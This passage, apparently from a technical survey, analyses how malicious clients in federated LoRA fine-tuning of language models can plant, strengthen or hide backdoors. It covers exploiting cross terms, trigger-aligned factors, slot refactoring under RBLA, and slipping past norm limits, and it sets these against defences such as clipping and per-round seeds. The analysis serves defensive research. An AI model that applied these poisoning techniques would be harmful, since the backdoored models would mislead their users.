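Across rounds, the attacker can change the input subspace that the adapter uses. Take ten clients, a rank-16 $A$ with orthonormal rows and a trigger vector $u$ of length 1, where $Au$ has a length of about 0.0625. In a round that trains $A$, the honest clients return $A$ unchanged, while the attacker returns $A+vu^\top$, where $v$ is the unit vector in the direction of $Au$. After averaging, $Au$ has a length of about $0.0625+0.1=0.1625$. In the next round, which trains $B$, the smallest change to the averaged $B$ that shifts the adapter's output on $u$ by a vector of length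 1 therefore has a norm of about 6, down from 16 before the attacker's upload.

The attacker's $A$ has a norm of 4.14, against 4.00 for an honest one, so a limit on the norm of $A$ would barely separate the two. A limit on the change in $A$ since the last broadcast would work better, because the attacker's $A$ has changed by 1 and the honest clients' have not changed at all. A check on the change in the product is less reliable, because that change is $Bvu^\top/N$, which is small if the attacker picks a $v$ that makes $Bv$ small. The upload then looks harmless even though it has prepared the subspace for the next round.

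After one round training $A$ and one training $B$, RoLoRA's global product is $\bar B\bar A$, the same expression as under separate averaging, but with the cross terms spread over the two rounds. This lets the server inspect one factor before the clients train the other. Chen and colleagues prove, again for a rank-one linear model, that the angle between the learned and the correct input direction shrinks geometrically. RoLoRA can therefore reduce the loss below the limit set by a frozen $A$, but the proof assumes that every client trains towards the same correct direction.

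LA-LoRA sounds similar but has quite different security properties. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has each client alternate between training $B$ and $A$ from one local step to the next. The client then uploads both factors, and the server averages them separately. This brings back the cross terms in full, along with all the uploads that exploit them. A malicious client doesn't need to alternate, since the server receives only the final pair.

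### Redrawing A may help a backdoor last

SPRA-LoRA, the method of Malekmohammadi and colleagues, freezes $A$ for only one round at a time. In each round, every client draws a new random $A_i$, resets $B_i$ to zero and trains only $B_i$. The server averages the products $B_iA_i$ and adds the result permanently to the model's weights. The update in a single round is as restricted as in FFA-LoRA, but the accumulated updates can reach full rank over many rounds.

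The method lets clients draw their own $A_i$, with a shared random seed as an option. A malicious client that draws its own could choose an $A_m$ aligned with its trigger, claim it was random, and so escape the factor of 16. Distances between $B$ uploads are also meaningless if each $B_i$ is paired with a different $A_i$. The server can avoid both problems by assigning one seed per round and generating $A$ from it when forming the products.

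Redrawing could also make a backdoor more persistent after the attacker leaves. For a linear layer with a frozen $A=Q$, *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* derives the best possible $B$:

$$B^\ast=\Delta W\,\mathbb E[xx^\top]\,Q^\top\big(Q\,\mathbb E[xx^\top]\,Q^\top\big)^{-1}.$$

$\Delta W$ is the update that the task requires, and $\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ describes the inputs. The optimum does not depend on the starting value of $B$, so if honest clients keep training until they reach it, they overwrite whatever the attacker put into $B$, even if their data never contain the trigger. Their data need to cover only 16 input numbers, which ordinary data will usually do.

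SPRA-LoRA stores the backdoor in the full weight matrix, which has 4096 input directions. Honest clients' data may never use the trigger's direction, in which case they produce no systematic gradient to correct the backdoor. The random projections still disturb the backdoor, but the disturbances average out over the draws and fade as the honest loss converges. If an attacker stays for several rounds, the backdoor also affects unrelated inputs less, because each new $A$ leaks differently. The leak to an unrelated input falls from about 25% of the backdoor's strength after one round to about 6% after sixteen.

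This argument only covers a linear layer. Real federations may stop training long before FFA-LoRA has overwritten anything, and training a deep network could erase a backdoor from the full weights for other reasons. An experiment could settle whether the argument holds in practice by removing the attacker midway through training and measuring the attack success rate under both schemes.

### When the clients share only A

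In FedSA-LoRA, client $i$ keeps its own $B_i$ and uses the adapter $B_i\bar A$, so every client ends up with a different model. The malicious client contributes $B_iA_m/N$ to client $i$'s update. It cannot directly change $B_i$, and it cannot move the adapter's output outside the column space of $B_i$.

The attacker can still choose which inputs activate $B_i$, the factor that client $i$ keeps private. Suppose the clients are training a sentiment classifier, and $B_i$ pushes the answer towards "positive" when it receives some vector $z$ of the adapter's $r$ internal values. If the attacker adds a multiple of $zu^\top$ to its $A$, then after aggregation the trigger $u$ adds a component along $z$ to the input of every client's $B_i$. The attacker cannot see $B_i$, but it may be able to find a good enough $z$ using its own $B$.

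FedSA-LoRA probably protects best against targeted backdoors when the clients are very different from one another. This inference rests on a test reported in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, in which three clients fine-tuned separately on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The learned $A$ matrices were more similar across clients than the $B$ matrices, and the $B$ matrices became less similar as the clients' data diverged.

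Sharing only $A$ offers less protection against general damage. The attacker can cancel the honest $A$ matrices, just as it could cancel the honest $B$ matrices in FFA-LoRA, and if it sets $\bar A$ to zero, it disables every client's adapter. The server cannot check the products $B_i\bar A$ because it never receives the $B_i$ matrices. Each client could test the new $\bar A$ with its own $B_i$ before accepting it, which would catch a disabled adapter but probably not a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

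### What freezing costs in accuracy

The papers report different accuracy losses from freezing $A$. The table lists accuracy in percent, averaged over tasks except in the first row.

| Experiment | Both factors averaged separately | $A$ frozen (FFA-LoRA) | Alternating rounds (RoLoRA) | Only $A$ shared (FedSA-LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, MNLI, 3 clients, very uneven data | 82.0 | 85.1 | – | – |
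| *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, language understanding, 3 clients | 89.3 | 89.4 | – | 90.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, language understanding, 3 clients | 88.2 | 87.5 | 88.3 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, language understanding, 50 clients | 70.7 | 76.5 | 85.8 | – |
| Malekmohammadi and colleagues, commonsense questions, 20 clients | 76.1 | 65.2 | 75.8 | 61.3 |
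| Malekmohammadi and colleagues, language understanding, 40 clients | 80.3 | 78.8 | 74.1 | 64.2 |

With three clients, freezing one factor hardly reduces accuracy, if at all. A few failed runs may explain the large gain in the first row, since ordinary LoRA's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 10.7 points over 20 runs, compared with 1.1 for FFA-LoRA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues report 17.12% accuracy for FFA-LoRA and 15.68% for ordinary LoRA.

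The results diverge with more clients. Chen and colleagues find that with 50 clients, FFA-LoRA scores nine points below RoLoRA but still above separate averaging. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* reports that FFA-LoRA still scores 91.27% on QNLI with 100 clients, about a point above separate averaging. That comparison used rank 8 and 1,000 rounds of training, while the 50-client results in the table used rank 4. Chen and colleagues also find that freezing hurts more when the adapters cover fewer layers, so having few trainable parameters may explain part of the disagreement.

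In the two experiments of Malekmohammadi and colleagues, FFA-LoRA trails RoLoRA by more than ten points on commonsense questions but leads it by almost five on language understanding. Clients had ranks from 4 to 128, so the team had to adapt FFA-LoRA, RoLoRA and FedSA-LoRA, which were not designed for unequal ranks. FedSA-LoRA's low scores also reflect partial participation, since a client's private $B$ improves only in the rounds that client joins. SPRA-LoRA scored 76.9 on commonsense questions and 83.3 on language understanding, but part of its improvement comes from matching learning rates to each client's rank. With the same learning rate for all clients, redrawing $A$ raised the language-understanding score from FFA-LoRA's 78.8 to 80.3.

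Under differential privacy, Liu and colleagues find that FFA-LoRA scores 81.7% on MNLI, close to LA-LoRA's 83.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, an image-classification task, FFA-LoRA scores 39.8% and LA-LoRA 62.0%, or 53.1% without its gradient-smoothing filter. How much accuracy freezing loses therefore appears to depend on the task. This matters for security because, where honest clients lose almost no accuracy with a frozen random $A_0$, the subspace is wide enough for a whole legitimate task and probably for a backdoor too.

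## What stacking and product averaging let through

Freezing A makes averaging exact, but honest clients can no longer train it. Stacking and product averaging are also exact, and they let every client train both factors. This includes the attacker, whose product enters the aggregate undistorted. Unless a test is named, the conclusions about attackers below follow from the algebra.

### How stacking works

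FLoRA, the stacking method of Wang and colleagues, runs each round as follows:

1. Every client starts a fresh adapter with the usual initialisation and trains both factors.
2. Client $i$ uploads $B_i$ and $A_i$.
3. The server multiplies each $A_i$ by the client's weight $p_i$, places the $B$ matrices side by side and piles the $A$ matrices on top of one another.
4. It sends the whole stack to every client.
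5. Each client adds the stack's product to its copy of the base weights, discards its old adapter and returns to step 1.

Two rank-one clients are enough to see why this is exact. Let $b_i$ be client $i$'s column and $a_i$ its row. Then

$$\begin{bmatrix} b_1 & b_2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}p_1a_1\\ p_2a_2\end{bmatrix}=p_1b_1a_1+p_2b_2a_2.$$

Matrix multiplication pairs the first column only with the first row, so $b_1$ is never multiplied by $a_2$. The weight $p_i$ multiplies only one factor, because weighting both would scale their product by $p_i^2$.

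The merge in step 5 keeps the rank under control. Stacking adapters from ten rank-16 clients gives a rank of 160. If each client then trained an adapter of that rank, the next stack would have rank 1,600 and the one after it 16,000, more than a 4096 by 4096 matrix can have. Singhal and colleagues reject a growing adapter for this reason. Ramesh and Dass (2026) explain in *Spectral Transformation for Layer-wise Global Rank Discovery in Federated LoRA* that clients also cannot simply cut the stack down to rank 16, because its rows and columns are not ordered by importance.

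Restarting the adapters may make the trained model worse. In runs of one to three rounds, Wang and colleagues found FLoRA better than FedIT. A Llama model trained on the Wizard instruction data scored 4.21 against 3.07 on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades chat answers. When Singhal and colleagues merged and restarted the adapters over 50 rounds with a much smaller model, it averaged 53.5 on language-understanding tasks, against 84.4 with their own method. The two results are compatible if the damage from restarting builds up over the rounds. The damage affects only honest clients, since an attacker can upload a finished pair of factors every round.

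### The effect of one upload

Under stacking, client $m$ adds only $p_mB_mA_m$ to the model, so attacks that rely on cross terms, such as the earlier uploads $(10,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, fail. Factoring the same product $B_mA_m$ differently leaves the aggregate unchanged, but it can still mislead a server that inspects the factors.

The direct attack, however, becomes stronger, because the attacker's product keeps its full weight of 0.1 with ten equally weighted clients. The attacker can also align $A_m$ with its trigger, which FFA-LoRA prevents.

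To install a backdoor at full strength in one round, the attacker has to multiply its product by ten, which it can do by multiplying each factor by $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. A server that only compares factor norms would therefore measure norms about three times too large, even though the product added to the model is ten times too large.

An attacker who takes part in many rounds needs no multiplier, because merged updates add up. If the attacker sends the same product every round and the honest clients neither reinforce nor correct the backdoor, the base weights contain that product at a strength of $10\times0.1=1.0$ after ten rounds. The earlier calculation for product averaging, where the adapter persists between rounds, gave 0.65. In three rounds, the longest run that Wang and colleagues report, the attacker would reach only 0.3.

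The server can scale down all uploads by the same factor. Wang and colleagues tried giving each of ten clients a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2 instead of 0.1 and found no single weight that was best in every case. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, did best at 0.01 on one dataset, while the larger Llama did better with larger weights. Where 0.01 is enough for the honest task, it also makes the backdoor ten times weaker in absolute terms than it would be at 0.1, but the attacker's share of the aggregate stays the same.

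Stacking also makes it easy to remove a client. Client $m$'s contribution occupies $r$ known columns of the wide $B$ and $r$ known rows of the tall $A$, so the server can delete or shrink that block without touching the others. Even after the merge, a server that has kept the upload can subtract $p_mB_mA_m$ from the base weights. This removes the attacker's direct contribution exactly, but not what honest clients learned in later rounds while training on the poisoned model. Separate averaging doesn't allow this subtraction, because the merged update also contains products of the attacker's factors with everyone else's.

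### After the merge

Every adapter starts the next round with a product of zero, so if an attacker plants a backdoor in round three and then behaves honestly, the round-four uploads contain no trace of it, even though the backdoor is still fully active in the model. Deleting FLoRA's current adapter does not remove the backdoor, whereas deleting FedIT's single global adapter restores the pretrained model, because that adapter holds everything the federation has learned.

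A server that has kept the original weights can still subtract them from the current weights. The difference is the sum of all merged products, but the server can't tell from it which client supplied which part. After three rounds with ten clients each at rank 16, the difference can have rank 480, and a backdoor may take up only one of those directions.

Merging can be temporary. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Hu and Xu, 2026) splits the adapter into rank-one modules, and a client with little memory merges the modules it does not train into its base weights for one round. The server keeps all the modules separate, so it can inspect or delete them later.

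The earlier argument about SPRA-LoRA, which also adds its updates to the full weights, suggests that honest training often won't erase a merged backdoor. The closest measurement comes from *STAIN-FL* (2026), which attacks federated models that detect anomalies in surveillance video. With attacks that changed only a small part of the update, backdoor accuracy peaked at 56.7% under FedAvg and stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack ended. That makes long persistence plausible for merged adapters, but the number of rounds probably doesn't carry over to language models.

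### What the broadcast reveals

FLoRA sends the whole stack to every client, including the malicious one. The attacker can find its own block and read the other clients' blocks. It learns how large the honest products were in the previous round and which directions they used, and can keep its next upload within that range. It could also resend an honest client's adapter from that round with a backdoor added to one of the sixteen directions.

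Wang and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem and propose cutting every adapter into rank-one pieces and stacking them in random order. They argue that a malicious client then cannot reassemble anyone's adapter, but they report no attempt to do so. The argument is doubtful when clients have different amounts of data. The rows of a random Gaussian $A$, with 4096 entries each, have the same norm to within about 1%, and ordinary training often leaves $A$ close to its initial value. The server then multiplies client $i$'s rows by $p_i$, the client's share of the data. If one client holds 12% of the data and another 8%, the first client's rows will have norms about 50% larger, and sorting the pieces by row norm may be enough to regroup them. Multiplying $B$ by $p_i$ instead would probably leak less, because the columns of $B$ have no common starting norm.

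Shuffling also does not hide the sum. Any client can multiply out the stack and subtract its own product to get the combined update of all the other clients.

How much a client sees depends on the implementation. As Zhang, Hu and Xu describe FLoRA, each client loads the updated weight matrix from the server, which reveals only the sum of the products. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the client downloads 16.8 million numbers instead of the 1.3 million in a stack of rank 160. The server could provide the same privacy with a smaller download by sending the factors of the aggregate's singular value decomposition, which depend only on the sum. Only the server could then pick out a suspicious client's block.

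### FedEx-LoRA moves the covariance into the frozen weights

Singhal and colleagues wanted exact aggregation without restarting the adapters. In their method, FedEx-LoRA, the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately, as in FedIT, and clients continue training from those averages. The server also computes the residual

$$\Delta W_{\text{res}}=\frac1N\sum_iB_iA_i-\bar B\bar A$$

and every client adds it to the frozen weights. The adapter contributes $\bar B\bar A$ and the frozen weights contribute the rest, so the model as a whole receives the exact average of the products.

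The residual is the covariance between the clients' factors, the same quantity that separate averaging leaves out. To find the attacker's share, let $\bar B_h$ and $\bar A_h$ be the honest clients' averages and $C_h$ the covariance among the honest clients alone. Then

$$\Delta W_{\text{res}}=\frac{N-1}{N}\,C_h+\frac{N-1}{N^2}\,(B_m-\bar B_h)(A_m-\bar A_h).$$

The second term comes from the attacker. With ten clients, the product of the attacker's two deviations reaches the model with a total weight of 0.1, of which 0.09 goes into the frozen weights and 0.01 into the adapter. In the earlier example with the upload $(10,10)$, the adapter has a strength of 3.61 and the frozen weights absorb 7.29. If a backdoor departs from the honest average in both factors, inspecting the global adapter will therefore reveal only a tenth of the product of those deviations.

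The server has to compute the residual anyway and could monitor its size. Among honest clients the residual shrank over later rounds, so a large one late in training would be suspicious. This check would miss an attacker that changes its adapter only slightly, because the residual contains the product of two small deviations. But almost all of such an attack stays in the adapter, where later inspection can find it.

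FedEx-LoRA also leaves the attacker some influence through the cross terms. The residual cancels their effect on the model's output in the current round, but they still change the factors from which honest clients train next. In the one-direction example, an attacker that keeps sending the broadcast factors with both signs reversed shrinks the average of each factor to 0.8 of its value per round. The attacker's product looks honest, and the model's output does not change. But under plain gradient descent, the product $ba$ changes at a speed proportional to $a^2+b^2$, so training slows to 64% of its original speed after one round and, if the honest clients make no progress in between, to about 1% after ten. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, would weaken this effect.

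### Limiting the products

Since the aggregate contains the clients' products, the server should limit those. To clip them, it replaces $B_i$ with

$$\min\!\Big(1,\frac{M}{\|B_iA_i\|_F}\Big)B_i,$$

which takes little computation, as the norm follows from small $r$ by $r$ matrices. The clipped upload keeps its rank and fits into the stack as before. One client can then change the model by at most $p_mM$ per round. In FLoRA this is a limit on each round and not on the total, so after $T$ rounds a persistent attacker may have contributed $Tp_mM$.

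Attackers can plan for such a limit. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume malicious clients that deliberately stay close to the broadcast model and measure their change on the composed product. Clipping doesn't alter such an upload, but the limit still forces the attacker to keep it small.

Robust aggregators raise the problem of rank. Krum selects a single client's product, which fits into an ordinary adapter. An average of several clipped products can have a rank of up to $Nr$, like any other average. The coordinate-wise median can exceed even that. Take the three rank-one matrices

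$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The entry-by-entry median of three rank-one products can have full rank, however large the matrices are. For two-by-two matrices, for example, the median can be the identity matrix, which has rank two. To compute the median, the server also has to write out every product in full, which for ten clients means 168 million numbers per weight matrix.

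If the result's rank exceeds $r$, the server can merge it into the base weights, with the consequences for persistence already described, or truncate it to the nearest matrix of rank $r$. Truncation preserves much of a robustness guarantee. If the robust aggregate lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the update that the honest clients want, and that update has rank $r$ or less, the truncated aggregate lies within $2\varepsilon$ of it. If the update has a higher rank, the bound grows by the distance between the update and its nearest matrix of rank $r$.

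### Compact product averaging and what it discards

FlexLoRA forms the dense average before truncating it. Two methods from 2026 get the same truncated result from the factors alone. *FedPA-LoRA* and Ramesh and Dass, whose method is called SpecTraL, both stack the factors and then apply a QR decomposition to each stack, which separates an orthonormal set of directions from a small square matrix:

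$$B_{\text{stack}}=Q_BR_B,\qquad A_{\text{stack}}^\top=Q_AR_A,\qquad B_{\text{stack}}A_{\text{stack}}=Q_B\,(R_BR_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top.$$

The core matrix $R_BR_A^\top$ has the same nonzero singular values as the full aggregate, but for ten clients at rank 16 it is only 160 by 160. The server decomposes the core, keeps the largest singular values and multiplies the result back into two thin factors. According to *FedPA-LoRA*, this takes on the order of $N^2dr^2$ operations, compared with $d^3$ for the dense decomposition. In the same example with $d=4096$, that is roughly 105 million operations instead of 69 billion. A randomised version, which multiplies the factors by a thin random matrix instead of stacking them, reduces the count to the order of $Ndr^2$.

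Truncation can remove an attack or favour it, depending on how much the honest clients agree. Suppose nine honest clients and one attacker each send a product of norm 1. Each honest client spreads its norm evenly over 16 directions, while the attacker puts all of its norm into one direction that no honest client uses. The attacker's direction then has a singular value of 0.1 in the average.

- If the honest clients use the same 16 directions, each of these has a singular value of 0.225. A truncation to rank 16 keeps them all and discards the attack, which would need to be more than 2.25 times as large to survive.
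- If no two honest clients share a direction, the average contains 144 honest directions with a singular value of only 0.025 each. The same truncation keeps the attack in full and just 15 of the honest directions.

Methods that choose the rank automatically depend on similar details. FLoRIST, an earlier method that Ramesh and Dass describe, keeps the fewest directions that account for a share $\tau$ of the sum of the squared singular values. In the example above, when the honest clients agree, $\tau=0.98$ discards the attack and $\tau=0.99$ keeps it. The best $\tau$ for accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 across models and datasets, so a server that tunes $\tau$ for accuracy might either discard the attack or keep it.

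SpecTraL replaces $\tau$ with ScreeNOT, a statistical method that estimates where the strong singular values end and a tail of noise begins. Ramesh and Dass interpret the strong directions as the consensus among clients and the tail as the peculiarities of individual clients. That interpretation is risky when a client is malicious, because a singular value measures how strong a direction is, not how many clients support it. The server could check the support for a kept direction with output vector $u$ and input vector $v$, because the singular value equals $\sum_ip_i\,u^\top B_iA_iv$ and each term is one client's contribution. An honest client with unusual data could also dominate a direction, so finding a dominant client would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove an attack.

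*FedPA-LoRA* restricts the attacker in another way, by having clients keep their own factors from round to round instead of loading the aggregated adapter. Each client adds a penalty to its training loss, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|B_iA_i-B_gA_g\|_F^2$, which pulls its product towards the global one. A malicious client can therefore shift the global product but cannot overwrite anyone's factors, and a smaller $\lambda$ weakens its influence on the other clients. The global adapter $B_gA_g$ still contains whatever part of the attack survives truncation, so the protection is of little use to someone who deploys that adapter.

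### Tests with malicious clients

As of October 2026, arXiv appears to have no experiments that include a malicious client in FLoRA or FedEx-LoRA. The exactness of the aggregation and the weight of the attacker's product follow from algebra, so they don't need to be tested. But only experiments with real training can show how long a merged backdoor lasts, whether shuffled pieces can be regrouped, and how often truncation discards an attack. For now, there are only the arguments above on these questions.

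Some attacks on plain product averaging may exist. Dong and colleagues classify four earlier attacks (LoBAM, LoRATK, PaaA and LoRA-FL) as assuming that the server aggregates the full product, but that does not mean any of them involved stacking, repeated merging or a residual correction.

Results for robust aggregators on federated language models give some reason for caution about clipping. *FedLNS* (2026) raised the share of malicious clients from zero to 40% and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity rose by 28% under FedAvg, 48% under FedAvg with a norm limit, 36% under the trimmed mean, 18% under the median and 17% under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected uploads. Each increase is relative to the same rule's perplexity without an attack, so the norm limit did not necessarily produce the worst model. The defence that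 *FedLNS* proposes had a perplexity of about 1,247 even without an attack, which is very poor for a language model, and the ranking could well change with a stronger model.

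## How unequal ranks redistribute influence

The earlier worked examples gave every client an adapter of the same rank. When ranks differ, the server needs a rule for how much the extra part of a larger adapter counts, and some methods give a client more influence because it uploads a higher rank. The security conclusions below follow from the aggregation rules, not from the cited tests, which measured accuracy in federations with only honest clients.

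### Why the factors do not fit together

A higher rank uses more bandwidth and can improve accuracy. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity*, raised the rank of a Llama adapter from 8 to 256 in non-federated training on mathematics problems. The adapter grew from 13 to 416 megabytes, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.3% to 74.1%. Rank has less effect on computing time. In *RBLA+*'s tests on three Pixel phones, cutting the rank from 32 to 4 reduced the upload by more than 80% but shortened a training step by only 5 to 9%. Clients with more data, or more varied data, may also need a higher rank.

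Suppose a phone trains at rank 4 and a hospital at rank 16. For a weight matrix with 4096 columns, the phone's $A$ has 4 rows and the hospital's has 16, so the server can't average them entry by entry. *SDFLoRA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls such an average ill-defined unless the server pads or truncates the factors. The two products $BA$ do have the same shape, but their average may have too high a rank to fit the phone's adapter.

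An adapter can be treated as a list of slots, where slot $s$ consists of column $b_s$ of $B$ and row $a_s$ of $A$. The product $BA$ is then the sum $\sum_s b_sa_s$. The phone has slots 1 to 4 and the hospital has slots 1 to 16. The numbering is arbitrary, since a client can swap two slots in both factors without changing the product. Slots match across clients only because all clients start the round from the same broadcast.

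### Ways to fill the missing slots

- Zero padding, which HetLoRA uses, adds empty slots to the smaller adapters and then averages $A$ and $B$ separately over all clients. Each client gets back as many of the leading slots as its rank allows.
- RBLA averages each slot only over the clients that have it. If $c_s$ is the total weight of those clients, client $i$ gets the weight $p_i/c_s$ in that slot.
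- Replication fills the empty slots of smaller adapters with components aggregated from the higher-rank clients.
- FlexLoRA averages the products, applies a singular value decomposition and sends each client the strongest directions that fit its rank.

Stacking also accepts unequal ranks, as its factors need not match in shape.

Replication and RBLA can give the same result. If the server fills a missing slot with the weighted average $\bar x$ of the clients that have it, the average over all clients is $c_s\bar x+(1-c_s)\bar x=\bar x$, which is also RBLA's result. *PreLort* (Waseem, Tastan et al., 2026) also averages only over the clients that have a given group of slots, but it averages gradients instead of finished factors. In its illustration, four clients have ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16, so only the rank-16 client determines slots 9 to 16.

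Neither zero padding nor RBLA is clearly more accurate with honest clients. On MNLI with ten clients, *RBLA+* reports 62.3% accuracy for zero padding and 50.3% for RBLA when clients with more data had higher ranks. With the ranks reversed, zero padding reached 43.5% and RBLA 57.8%. These are single runs, so the exact gaps may not be reliable.

### What a high rank buys

Take ten equally weighted clients, eight of rank 4 and two of rank 16, and let one of the two larger clients be malicious. Only the malicious client $m$ and one honest client $h$ have slots 5 to 16. In each of these slots, the two rules produce

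$$\text{zero padding: }\ \frac{b_h+b_m}{10}\cdot\frac{a_h+a_m}{10},\qquad \text{RBLA: }\ \frac{b_h+b_m}{2}\cdot\frac{a_h+a_m}{2}.$$

The attacker's share of each averaged factor is 1/10 under zero padding and 1/2 under RBLA. The slot's product is 25 times larger under RBLA, because both factors are five times larger. *RBLA+* gives the general relation

$$M_s^{\text{zero}}=c_s^2\,M_s^{\text{RBLA}},$$

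where $M_s$ is the product in slot $s$, and the uploads, client weights and scaling are the same under both rules. Here $c_s=0.2$ and $c_s^2=1/25$.

The honest rank-16 client gains as much influence as the attacker. The eight rank-4 clients lose influence because their empty slots no longer dilute anything. The table gives the weight of the attacker's product $b_ma_m$, depending on where the attacker puts it. It includes raFLoRA, Wu and colleagues' proposed method, which averages the products in each slot over the clients that have that slot.

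| Rule | Slots 1 to 4 (ten clients) | Slots 5 to 16 (two clients) | A slot that only the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| RBLA | 1/100 | 1/4 | 1 |
| FlexLoRA | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| raFLoRA | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1 |

An attacker can refactor its adapter to move a backdoor from slot 1 to slot 16, which leaves the product of the adapter's two matrices unchanged but raises the backdoor's weight under RBLA from 1/100 to 1/4. If the server accepts any rank, the attacker can upload an adapter of rank 17 and be the only client with a slot 17. The server then copies that slot into the global adapter without averaging it.

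RBLA undermines norm limits. To install a backdoor at full strength in one round, the attacker has to make both LoRA factors ten times larger under zero padding. Under RBLA, doubling them is enough in slots 5 to 16, and slot 17 requires no enlargement.

A server can assign ranks itself instead of letting clients choose, though this doesn't help if the attacker legitimately holds a high rank. It can also set a minimum for $c_s$ when it computes the weights. With a minimum of 0.5, the attacker's product in slots 5 to 16 would have a weight of 1/25 instead of 1/4. The honest rank-16 client would lose the same amount of influence, so the server would give up some of the benefit of having higher-rank clients.

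The server also has to know each client's scaling factor $\alpha/r$, which usually differs between clients when their ranks do. RBLA+, which extends RBLA, multiplies both of a client's low-rank factors by $\sqrt{s_i/s_s}$, where $s_i$ is the client's scaling factor and $s_s$ is the server's. If a client falsely reports a scaling factor four times the server's, the product of its low-rank factors is therefore multiplied by four. The server should apply any norm limit after this conversion, because otherwise an attacker can pass the check with a small upload that the server then enlarges.

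Slots can also become empty during training. In one test in *RBLA+*, ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and the server then set every slot beyond the largest participating rank to zero for all clients. Honest training can't refill such a slot, because the gradient for each factor is multiplied by the other factor, which is also zero. On MNLI, the number of slots that could still be in use fell from five to three within 55 rounds. A malicious client can fill an empty slot by submitting values it chose itself. Honest clients return zeros there, so after aggregation the slot contains only the attacker's values.

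### Who receives the attack after truncation

FlexLoRA gives every client the same weight in all directions, but its singular value decomposition determines which clients receive an attack. Suppose the honest part of the average has singular values 4, 2 and 1, and the attacker adds a direction with singular value 1.5 that is orthogonal to the honest ones on both the input and output sides. The server sorts the directions by singular value, giving 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.

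- A client of rank 4 receives everything.
- A client of rank 3 receives the attack and loses the honest direction of strength 1.
- A client of rank 2 receives neither the attack nor the weakest honest direction.

With ten equally weighted clients, the attacker needs an upload of strength 15 to have a strength of 1.5 in the average. To reach the rank-2 clients, the attacker needs a strength of more than 20, and to reach the rank-1 clients, more than 40. Small adapters therefore offer some protection, but only against attacks weaker than the honest directions that fit into them.

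Shen and colleagues describe this kind of truncation as a filter that keeps the dominant, transferable directions and removes those more likely to be noise. But as with SpecTraL, a dominant direction may come from a single client.

RBLA truncates by slot number instead. A rank-4 client always receives slots 1 to 4, so an attacker that hides its backdoor in slot 16 to gain weight can't reach the smaller clients in that round. But this protection greatly reduces accuracy. In one layer of a trained image model, *RBLA+* found that the first quarter of the slots reproduced the aggregate with a relative error of 98%, compared with 14% for the same number of singular directions. RBLA+ therefore keeps RBLA's averaging rule but truncates by singular value, and it scored higher than RBLA in 24 of 26 comparisons. However, this change removes the protection for smaller clients. An attacker can still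 use slot 16 to get a weight of 1/4, and if the resulting direction is strong enough, the decomposition moves it to the front and the server sends it to every client.

Another method, by Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *FedHL*, changes how truncated clients contribute. A rank-2 client in the example returns an adapter without the attack, which dilutes the attack in FlexLoRA's next average. FedHL instead adds the client's change during training to the complete global update from the previous round:

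$$W_{t+1}=\sum_i p_i\big[W_t+(W_{t+1}^i-W_t^{r_i})\big].$$

$W_t^{r_i}$ is the truncated update that client $i$ received, and $W_{t+1}^i$ is what it returned. This prevents truncation from eroding directions contributed by honest clients, but also those contributed by malicious ones.

FedHL also bases each client's aggregation weight on its truncation error $\hat r_i=\|W_t-W_t^{r_i}\|_F^2$. The weight is proportional to $1/(\hat r_i^2+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, so clients that receive a more complete copy of the global update get more weight. Peng and colleagues derive this formula by minimising a bound on the convergence error, and it makes sense if every client is honest. But suppose nine clients have rank 2, the attacker has rank 3, and the global update has singular values 4, 2, 1.5 and 1. The truncation error is $1.5^2+1^2=3.25$ for each rank-2 client and 1 for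 the attacker, which gives the attacker 54% of the total weight if $\epsilon$ is negligible.

In their experiments, Peng and colleagues use a softmax function to moderate extreme weights. If they apply it directly to the weights from the formula, the attacker's share falls to 15%, still more than the 10% it would have under equal weights.

### How rank collapse happens

Truncation also affects what the clients return in later rounds. In FlexLoRA, only the larger clients receive the weaker directions, so only they can send those directions back, yet the server still divides by the total number of clients. Wu and colleagues write the resulting update as

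$$\Delta W=\sum_h\frac{C_h}{M}\,\overline{\Delta W}_h,$$

where $h$ runs over groups of slots, $M$ is the number of participating clients, $C_h$ is the number that have group $h$, and $\overline{\Delta W}_h$ is the average over just those clients. In the ten-client example, the server multiplies the average for slots 5 to 16 by 2/10. This is an exact result for a single round and needs no assumption about training.

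The reduction can build up from round to round. If the two rank-16 clients return a weak direction unchanged, its strength falls to 20% of its original value after one round, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. Wu and colleagues track the energy of each direction, meaning its squared singular value, and define rank collapse as almost all the energy ending up within the smallest client's rank.

To prove that the decline is geometric, they assume that the singular directions stay fixed, that their order never changes and that clients only rescale them. Let $\rho_0$ be the initial share of energy within the smallest rank. If each round multiplies the energy of the weaker directions by at most a fraction $\gamma<1$ of the factor for the stronger ones, then after $T$ rounds the share of energy outside the smallest rank is at most

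$$\frac{1-\rho_0}{\rho_0}\,\gamma^T.$$

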